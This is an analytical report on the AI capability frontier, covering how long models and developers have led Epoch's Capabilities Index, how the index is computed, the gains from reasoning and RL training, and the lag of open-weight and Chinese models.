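On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, Sam Altman answered questions on Reddit (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). He called DeepSeek's model very good and promised that OpenAI would make better ones. But he expected OpenAI to "maintain less of a lead" than in earlier years (Thurrott, *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*).

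Altman's comment that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history was about openness. He thought the company needed a different open-source strategy and said it was discussing whether to release model weights. According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI was on the wrong side of history*, he also said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy wasn't the company's highest priority.

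Altman had good reason to sound more confident, because OpenAI was reportedly preparing one of the largest financing rounds in history. A chief executive in that position does not volunteer that the lead is shrinking unless it is hard to deny. He still predicted that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead, and the company had evidence to support him. On the day of the Reddit session, it released o3-mini, a small model from the generation after o1. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini scored 87.3% on AIME 2024, 7.5 points above R1. Before that release, DeepSeek had been level with OpenAI's best released model on that exam for eleven days.

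## How long has any model or developer stayed on top?

DeepSeek matched OpenAI for eleven days on a fifteen-question mathematics exam. That is a poor guide to who led overall, and the best models now score so high on such exams that the results hardly separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broader measure from Epoch AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. After GPT-4 lost first place on the ECI in February 2024, no model held it for as long as 100 days through June 2026. But OpenAI held first place for about 93% of the time between o1-mini's release in September 2024 and June 2026 because it kept replacing its own best model, though its margin was often tiny.

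### How the index puts different tests on one scale

Models released years apart have rarely taken the same tests. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once it becomes too easy, and an old model would score close to zero on the hard ones that replace it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted a method from educational testing, item response theory, which compares students who sat different exams. Each model *m* gets a single number for its capability, *C*ₘ. Each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty, *D*_b, and a slope, *α*_b. The expected score, between 0 and 1, is

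score(*m*, *b*) = σ( *α*_b × (*C*ₘ − *D*_b) ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a much weaker model near 0%, and a much stronger one near 100%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

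| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The difficulties and slopes aren't known in advance, so they have to be estimated together with the capabilities. Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a least-squares routine to adjust them all until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs.

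The gaps don't matter much as long as enough models have tests in common. Suppose models A and B took one test, and B and C took another. A and C share no test, but if B did slightly better than A, and C far better than B, the program places C well above A. The program doesn't use release dates or training compute.

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every capability and difficulty would not change the results. Epoch therefore had to choose a scale, and it set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. One ECI point is worth at most about five percentage points on a benchmark like ARC-AGI and about two on one like WeirdML. Epoch also noted that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluator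 METR.

Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity, though it can't describe everything a model does. It works fairly well, with the formula accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors followed a pattern. Claude models scored higher than predicted at fixing software bugs but lower on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. If developers tune a model for well-known benchmarks, the index also overestimates its ability.

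### What Epoch changed in November 2026

On 4 November 2026, Epoch published a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry on a new way of fitting the index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Its core is still the formula above.

Least squares produces one best value for each capability, difficulty and slope, while the new Bayesian model produces a distribution of plausible values. Epoch reports the mean with a 90% credible interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so noisier benchmarks have less influence on the result. It assumes less scatter in scores near 0% or 100% than in the middle.

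Comparing two models directly helps show which one leads. Their separate uncertainty intervals can overlap even when one is very probably better, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts both models' estimates in the same direction. With a Bayesian model, Epoch can draw thousands of plausible sets of values and count how often one AI model ranks higher than the other.

The tenures and lags below rest on scores from July and September 2026, before this revision.

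### Tenure by model

In a study that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced on 8 July, Epoch counted the days from each leading model's release to the release of the next model with a higher score. These are Epoch AI's six longest tenures:

| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
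| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 as the top model on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models, including Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's first two reasoning models each led for about twice that long.

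Epoch counts any rise in the top estimated score, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5 Pro ended GPT-5's tenure by scoring 0.29 points more, and o3-pro ended o3's by scoring 0.45 more. If a new leader had to win by at least half a point, o3 would have led for 113 days and GPT-5 for 103, and o1 would no longer be in second place. GPT-4's record would also have been shorter if GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version that Epoch dates to January 2024, had scored about 0.2 points higher.

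Epoch also used its current estimates to decide who led at earlier dates. In October 2024, for example, people had fewer test results and might have ranked the models differently. The estimates change as Epoch adds results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in the data of 1 September 2026 but 152 on a later page, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. That two-point change is larger than many of the margins by which one model has overtaken another.

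### Tenure by developer

Epoch's study ranks models rather than developers. The table below is a separate calculation, based on Epoch's dates and scores, that counts consecutive leading models from the same developer as one lead.

| Period | Top developer | Leading models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sept 2024 to 25 March 2025 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| 25 March to 16 April 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
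| 16 April to 18 Nov 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| 18 Nov to 11 Dec 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 to 9 June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |

OpenAI therefore led for 590 of the 635 days. (The 98 days that Epoch gives for o1 imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 25 March 2025, but Epoch AI dates it to 31 March in the September data. With the later date, OpenAI's total is 596.)

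OpenAI was much less dominant just before o1. In the 196 days between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and o1-mini, Anthropic led for 124 days and OpenAI for 72. OpenAI's share of time in the lead rose from 37% to 93% once it had reasoning models. This is about the best evidence available that going first gave it a lasting advantage.

OpenAI's time in front doesn't prove that o1's training approach gives a lasting lead, because Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others had reasoning models by February 2025 and OpenAI still led for most of the next 15 months. Something else must also have helped, possibly the pace of its releases. Ten OpenAI models took the lead on the index in this period, compared with two from Google, so a rival that caught up with one OpenAI model often faced a better one a few weeks later.

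OpenAI would have been on top over exactly the same dates without its Pro versions, which may have an unfair advantage because they use more computing power for each answer. Its leading models would then have been o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The contest would have been closer, however, since the standard GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.25 points.

The end date of 9 June 2026 is doubtful too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch scored it one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160. In the data for the July study, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, 161.29 to 161.00, which would mean OpenAI's third run had not ended. By 1 September Fable 5 was back in front, 162.48 to 161.71. On those scores, Anthropic had led for 84 days and was still leading. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had passed Fable 5.

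### How far ahead was OpenAI?

The score gap between OpenAI's best model and the best from any other developer varied a lot within each of OpenAI's three runs. These figures also come from the September scores:

| OpenAI's run | Widest gap | Narrowest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 to March 2025 | 7.5 (o1 over Gemini 2.0 Flash, December) | 0.9 (o1 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February) |
| April to Nov 2025 | 3.4 (GPT-5 Pro over Claude Sonnet 4.5, October) | 0.6 (o3-pro over Grok 4, July) |
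| Dec 2025 to June 2026 | 5.8 (GPT-5.5 Pro over Claude Opus 4.7, April) | 1.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex over Claude Opus 4.6, February) |

The full o1 gave OpenAI the largest lead of the period, equal to about half the frontier's yearly gain since reasoning models arrived. DeepSeek-R1 cut that lead to 3.0 points after 34 days, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it to 0.9 after 69. o1 stayed on top for 98 days, but OpenAI's lead was large for only about the first five weeks.

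The first reasoning models also stand out in Epoch's 90% intervals. In the September data, seventeen models took the top spot after GPT-4. In fifteen cases, the new leader's interval overlaps the old leader's or, where Epoch fixed the old leader's score to set the scale, contains that score. The two exceptions are o1-mini, which beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points, and o1, which beat o1-mini by 6.0. Since o1, the largest margin for a new leader has been GPT-5.5 Pro's 3.2 points over GPT-5.4 Pro.

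Overlapping intervals don't mean that two models are equally good, and GPT-5.5 Pro very likely was better than its predecessor. But each of the five times the lead changed companies after o1, the new leader's interval overlapped the old leader's. That includes both times Google took the lead and both times OpenAI took it back. OpenAI's 93% is therefore best read as the share of the time it had the highest estimate. For some of those 590 days, nobody could have said with much confidence that its model was better than the runner-up.

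### How long did rivals take to match o1-mini, o1 and o3?

For o1-mini, o1 and o3 in turn, the table shows the first model from another developer with at least the same score.

| OpenAI model | Score | First to match it | Score | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (12 Sept 2024) | 136.64 | DeepSeek-R1 (20 Jan 2025) | 139.72 | 130 |
| o1 (17 Dec 2024) | 142.67 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March 2025) | 144.63 | 98 |
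| o3 (16 April 2025) | 147.06 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov 2025) | 153.06 | 216 |

The first lag is 130 days, the same as the gap between o1-preview and R1, because OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini together. On the ECI, however, R1 passed only o1-mini and scored three points below the full o1, which it had matched in mathematics.

Epoch counts from 17 December for o1, the date of the version OpenAI offered to software developers. ChatGPT customers had o1 from 5 December, and counting from then would make the lag 110 days.

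Rivals took about 84 days to reach o3's level if a near-tie counts, which is a fairer estimate than the 216 days they took to pass its score, though the longer figure may make it seem that OpenAI was pulling away. Eighty-four days after o3, xAI released Grok 4, which scored 146.91, only 0.15 points lower. That difference is worth less than one percentage point even on a steep benchmark like ARC-AGI, and in Epoch's July data both models scored 147.10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came equally close after 166 days. Gemini 3 Pro passed o3 by six points after 216 days, so Google had probably been capable of matching o3 for some time.

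Later models show no clear trend towards longer lags. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5 after 103 days, and on the September scores Fable 5 matched GPT-5.5 Pro after 47. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag is 126 days, or 56 if we ignore Claude Opus 4.6's 0.09-point shortfall. Ho and colleagues arrived at a similar figure from the spread of scores in late 2025. The ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's original scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year on that scale, so 0.2 units is a little over four months of progress.

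All of these lags measure how long OpenAI's fastest rival took to catch up. That rival was DeepSeek, Google, xAI or Anthropic at different times, and any given one of them usually took longer than the fastest. Open-weight and Chinese developers as a group have been further behind.

### Leads are also short when users vote

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, turns users' votes into scores with a rating system like the one used in chess. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 set a record there with 1,483 points, and Google's Gemini 3 beat it with 1,501 less than a day later, according to *The November Revolution* (2026). On a standard Elo scale, an 18-point lead means that users should prefer the higher-rated model only about 52.6% of the time.

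One such episode can't establish how long leads on LMArena usually last, especially since two big launches in the same week are an extreme case. The episode does show that the choice of measure affects which developers appear as leaders at all, since no xAI model topped the ECI between GPT-4's release and September 2026. Similarly, R1 was three points behind o1 on the ECI when the two tied for first place in the Arena. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, and many everyday questions are too easy to reveal a difference in reasoning.

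### The top of the ranking in November 2026

OpenAI regained first place on the ECI in the autumn of 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. It scored 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch also calculates the index for particular fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering, 167 to 164.

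Both companies have since released newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong's report of 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), named them as the top two models on the ECI. Other indices differ on which is better. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the new models on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in eleven fields from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, but they judged it to be bad at software engineering.

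Google is the only other company to have topped the ECI since o1-mini, but it is not in the leading pair now. Individual models fall down the ranking quickly. GPT-5.2 was second of the 151 models on Epoch's list when OpenAI released it in December 2025. Less than a year later, it shares 44th place among 242, 18 points below the best score.

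## How much did reasoning training add, and does scaling it make catching up dearer?

Progress at the frontier has been more than twice as fast since the first reasoning models appeared. Some of that gain comes from longer thinking, which any developer with a reasoning model can pay for. Some comes from RL, which used very little compute in 2024 but may have taken half of one developer's training compute by mid-2025. As a result, setting a new record has become much more expensive, but the cost of matching an old one has risen far less, if at all.

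### Fourteen points a year instead of six

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the models that had set records on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for non-reasoning models by 6. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher. If the non-reasoning line had continued to June 2026, it would have reached about 144, about 18 points below the reasoning line. The initial jump accounts for 4.7 points of that gap, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

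Epoch classified every model up to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the January version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. It classified every later model as reasoning. This mislabels some later models but has little effect on the lines, which use only the 13 reasoning and 10 non-reasoning models that set records.

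A bigger problem is that the non-reasoning models did not improve steadily. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. In the year after that, the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The figure of 6 points a year averages a flat year with a fast one, and the fast one came close to the pace of the reasoning models. (GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, so the first year may not have been as flat as it looks.)

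However, reasoning models may have helped produce that fast year. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* notes that the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 did well on AIME 2025, which suggests that xAI had trained it on the outputs of reasoning models. If other developers did the same, the trend line for non-reasoning models is too steep, and comparing against it understates what reasoning training added.

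### Did the speed-up start before o1?

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, using data up to December 2025, seems to rule out o1 as the cause of the faster rise in record scores. Epoch fitted two line segments to the scores and used a program to estimate when the slope changed. The slope rose from about 8 points a year to 15, and the estimated date of the change was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The 90% interval for that date ended on 19 August 2024, still before OpenAI had released any reasoning model.

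But Epoch required the two segments to meet, so its fit could not include a jump. If scores did jump in September 2024, the fit could best approximate that by starting the steep segment early. The two lines from September 2026 show how large this effect could be. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. So we would expect a break around April from either a jump in September or a real speed-up that spring. There is some sign of a speed-up, since the record rose by 3.5 points in the 16 weeks between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

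METR measures a model's time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes on its own half the time. Epoch found a 40% acceleration in METR's data in October 2024, a month after o1-preview. That date fits the reasoning explanation better, but the individual results complicate it. METR put o1-preview's horizon at 22 minutes and that of October's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, at 30. The intervals overlap heavily, so neither model was clearly ahead. The big rise on long software tasks came later, when o3 reached 91 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 reached 137 in August. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.5 months among recent models, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate.

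The most careful test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability, from a straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity. It judged the curves by how well they predicted models released after the data used to fit them. Progress had clearly accelerated on the ECI, the METR horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described this best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then a trend two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well.

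The fourth measure, built from the WeirdML tasks, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their RL on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show one rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a script can check the answer.

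Epoch does not attribute the acceleration to RL alone. In the same few months, developers also began using more compute on each answer and having models write out their reasoning at length. These changes affect a rival very differently.

### What longer thinking buys

The September scores include several pairs of closely related models that differ in how much they think:

| Less thinking | More thinking | Difference |
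|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025): 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025): 144.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5: 150.0 | GPT-5 Pro: 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2: 153.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro: 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4: 156.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5: 158.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.7 | 3.0 |

Switching from a chat model to a reasoning model of the same size added about six points, equal to five months of progress at the recent pace. But Alibaba's July 2025 model scored higher without reasoning than o1-mini did with it. The gains are smaller in the OpenAI pairs because both models in each pair reason. The 90% intervals overlap in every pair, so the apparent rise in the gain from 0.3 to 3.0 points may be partly noise.

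The first two pairs can't separate the effect of training from that of thinking time, because R1 had both more RL than V3 and much longer answers. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* separates them by comparing models at the same length of chain of thought. RL gave a noticeable boost at equal length, but a larger part of the improvement appeared only when the reasoning model used chains about 30 times as long, which RL had taught it to use productively. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes o1's advantage over GPT-4o as an algorithmic innovation, since OpenAI did not get it by using a lot more training compute. That is right about training, but by Ord's figures a good part of the cost moved to running the model, which customers pay for.

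Ord also compared successive OpenAI models at several token budgets. He found that o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match o3, and that o3 needed roughly three times as many to match GPT-5 on a software benchmark and on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI had used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. As a rule of thumb, Ord therefore suggests that using ten times as much RL compute improves performance about as much as letting a model use three times as many tokens.

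A rival one generation behind can use this rule too. If its model is about as good as o1, it can roughly match o3's answers by letting the model think three times as long. This takes more chips, which the rival can rent. But some models stop improving well before they reach the leader's score, and the rival pays for the extra computation on every question. For moderate gaps on this kind of test, though, the leader's advantage is largely that it can give the same answer using a third of the tokens.

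The ability to do RL well takes longer to acquire than chips. A developer has to find or write many hard problems with checkable answers, build graders that the model can't fool, and keep a long training run stable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how small the obstacles can be. In its setup, one group of chips generated answers while another updated the model, and the two groups calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training formula divides one probability by the other, so these differences affected training. With the last layer's arithmetic done at higher precision, training would level off at a score of 61% instead of 52%. Another company, MiniMax, had already found and published this fix, so a follower in late 2025 could read about a solution that the first company to run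 into the problem had to work out itself.

### How RL compute grew

The first reasoning models used little RL. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on R1's reasoning stages, about 5% of the cost of V3's final run. Before DeepSeek published that figure, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* had estimated about 6×10²³ FLOP, or $1 million, which was still only 20% of the cost of pretraining.

Some followers used even less compute. Microsoft used under 10²⁰ FLOP of RL for Phi-4-reasoning, less than a ten-thousandth of the pretraining compute. Nvidia used about 10²³ FLOP for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which scored about as well as R1 and o1. Both companies had first trained their models on reasoning written by other models, so these figures don't show how much compute a pioneer would need.

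OpenAI went from o1 to o3 with a tenfold increase, four months apart. Epoch warned that such growth could not last. Total training compute at the frontier grows about fourfold a year, and something that grows tenfold every few months soon becomes most of the total. Ord's numbers for this are easy to check. Counting pretraining as 1:

| RL relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase due to the last tenfold step |
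|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

By Ord's rule, each step in this table gives a similar improvement, but the first requires 9% more training compute and the last requires 450% more. Ord guesses that o1 and o3 were near the top of the table. For Grok 4, in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Epoch is less sure and assumes that RL compute was between 10% and 100% of pretraining compute. Outsiders know so little about these budgets that for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released that November, Epoch allowed for anything from 1% to 100%.

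### What more RL buys

OpenAI's launch chart for o1 suggested a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, found that the line eventually bends. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. They describe the success rate *R* after compute *C* as

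*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61%. Suppose a model starts at 21% and *B* is 2, close to their values for good recipes. The model reaches 25% with a third of *C*_mid, 41% with *C*_mid, and 57% with three times *C*_mid. Tripling the compute again adds only three and a half points.

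The largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second. Such predictions can help a developer reject a bad recipe early, which matters because the recipes had different performance ceilings and some that looked good at first fell behind later. Most of the finer choices affected only how fast the model reached its ceiling. This suggests that a rival with an ordinary recipe can often make up for lacking the leader's tricks by using more chips, except for the few tricks that raise the ceiling.

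The ceiling applies to one model trained on one set of problems. Longer chains of thought and a larger model both raised it. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. So RL is not a substitute for good pretraining, and a developer that falls behind in pretraining will also gain less from RL.

It is hard to tell from a short training run whether gains will soon level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line and an S-curve to 200 steps of training, and the two fitted almost equally well. By step 350, a model trained only on mathematics was still near the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code had levelled off. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* report shows straight-line gains over thousands of steps, and Cheng and colleagues cite a similar result from Meta for Muse Spark.

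Ord gives a more basic reason to expect poor returns in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimates that in pretraining, a model has about 3 bits of information available to learn from per token. In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, it gets at most one bit per attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. If it takes a million tokens, as a long software task might, it is three million times less.

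The one bit is a maximum, reached only when a model succeeds half the time. *Bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's blog, points out that the figure is far lower for most of training. Each result carries about 0.7 bits for the model that solved the problem whose answer was 204 in 3 of 16 attempts, and about 0.01 bits for a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Starting with a strong pretrained model therefore also reduces the compute that RL needs.

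Ord acknowledges that the argument sets only an upper limit and that some bits are more useful than others, since knowing whether a proof worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. The argument also doesn't fully explain the shallow slope in OpenAI's chart. If RL were always 30,000 times less informative than pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic axis would sit further to the right but be just as steep. A shallower curve requires RL to become even less informative relative to pretraining as training continues. It probably does, because developers keep moving to longer tasks, but Ord's figures don't show that this accounts for the whole slope.

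In October 2025 Ord expected perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase in RL, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Progress at the frontier has not slowed since. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to models up to June 2026, gives a score of 165.8 for mid-September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166. As a forecast of slower overall progress, Ord's argument would have been wrong so far. He could still be right about RL, because developers can also improve their models with better pretraining, longer thinking or new methods.

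### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

If RL only makes a model better at what it could already do occasionally, pretraining sets the limit and a leader can't get far ahead through RL alone. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that this was the case. They measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt,

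pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. Take two invented problems. The pretrained model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never.

| Attempts | Pretrained model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

RL has made the model four times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve one of the problems at all. Yue and colleagues found this tradeoff across several model families, RL algorithms and kinds of benchmark. They also found that the pretrained models could already produce the reasoning that the RL-trained models used.

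The measure can overstate the pretrained model's ability, because an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Cheng and colleagues note that grading the reasoning as well as the answer can change the comparison.

The main reply was that Yue and colleagues had studied training runs that were too short. In a project called ProRL, a team at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. As Khatri and colleagues summarise it, the model found solution strategies that its pretrained version lacked. The debate was still going in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supported the ProRL team's view.

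Cheng and colleagues found both effects. They trained models with 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. In most cases, the score on one attempt rose while the score on 1,024 attempts fell. On BoxNet, a planning task that the pretrained Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised the one-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%.

They don't think the BoxNet result proves that the model learned anything new. If the model already had a strategy that worked once in 10,000 attempts and RL made it work once in 100, the chance of it working at least once in 1,000 attempts would rise from under 10% to almost 100%. They also found that 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used an approach missing from the pretrained model's 16 answers to the same question. But an approach that the pretrained model uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing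 in 16 answers.

This distinction matters less to customers than to competitors. Without a way to check answers, a customer can't pick the one good attempt out of a thousand, so making rare successes common provides most of what customers want. For competitors, the evidence suggests that a developer with a good pretrained model already has most of the underlying ability, and that RL, at least in runs of this size, mainly makes the model use it more reliably. None of these experiments used nearly as much compute as xAI or OpenAI was using by then, so they can't settle what RL does at that scale.

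### From a million dollars to hundreds of millions

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in an essay that several companies could match o1 at once because RL on reasoning was new and everyone was still spending little on it. "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Epoch's article on scaling. He called this a "crossover point" and said that companies were already working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model, so Amodei had a motive to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but DeepSeek's later accounts support his point about cost.

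Within six months of R1, reasoning training at the frontier was no longer cheap. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train in total, and its assumptions imply that between 3.5×10²⁵ and 3.2×10²⁶ of that was RL. At the price DeepSeek paid for compute when it trained V3, about $6 million for 3×10²⁴ FLOP, the RL alone would have cost between $70 million and $650 million. That is at least 200 times what DeepSeek spent on R1's reasoning stages. These figures exclude the trial runs developers use to find out which problems and rewards work, and Epoch thinks those could cost far more than the final run.

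A follower can need much less compute than the leader used, which matters because few companies could afford the same amount. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking came out only 120 days after Grok 4 and nearly matched it on the ECI, with 146.1 points against 146.9. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2×10²⁴ FLOP in total, about a 120th as much as Grok 4. The estimate is rough, but even if it is several times too low, Moonshot used only a small fraction of Grok 4's compute. Moonshot could, however, build on methods that others had discovered. The gap between the models is also wider on METR's tests, where Grok 4's time horizon was 110 minutes and Kimi K2 Thinking's was 54.

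Amodei's argument therefore still holds for a developer willing to trail the leader by a few months, especially on tests with short, checkable answers, but no longer for one that wants to draw level. Anthropic could match GPT-5.5 Pro within 47 days in 2026 because it was training at a similar scale and its own RL programme was already running when OpenAI released the model.

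## How far behind are open-weight and Chinese developers?

Most careful measurements from the first half of 2026 put the best open-weight and Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Estimates vary a lot, though, and those for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 range from about five weeks to six months. Since o1, followers have mostly caught up faster, but the leaders also improve faster than they used to, so a lag of a few months now means a bigger difference in ability.

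Open-weight and Chinese developers overlap, but not completely. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a service. The American companies Meta, OpenAI and Amazon have also released open-weight models.

### Epoch's day-by-day comparison

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The day's lag is the time since that date.

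Epoch used a bootstrap to decide whether one model was significantly better than another. It repeatedly drew benchmark scores at random from its full collection, with replacement, and recalculated the whole index from each sample. If the open-weight model beat an earlier leader in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counted it as having caught up. Both models' scores came from the same sample each time, so shared errors cancel out.

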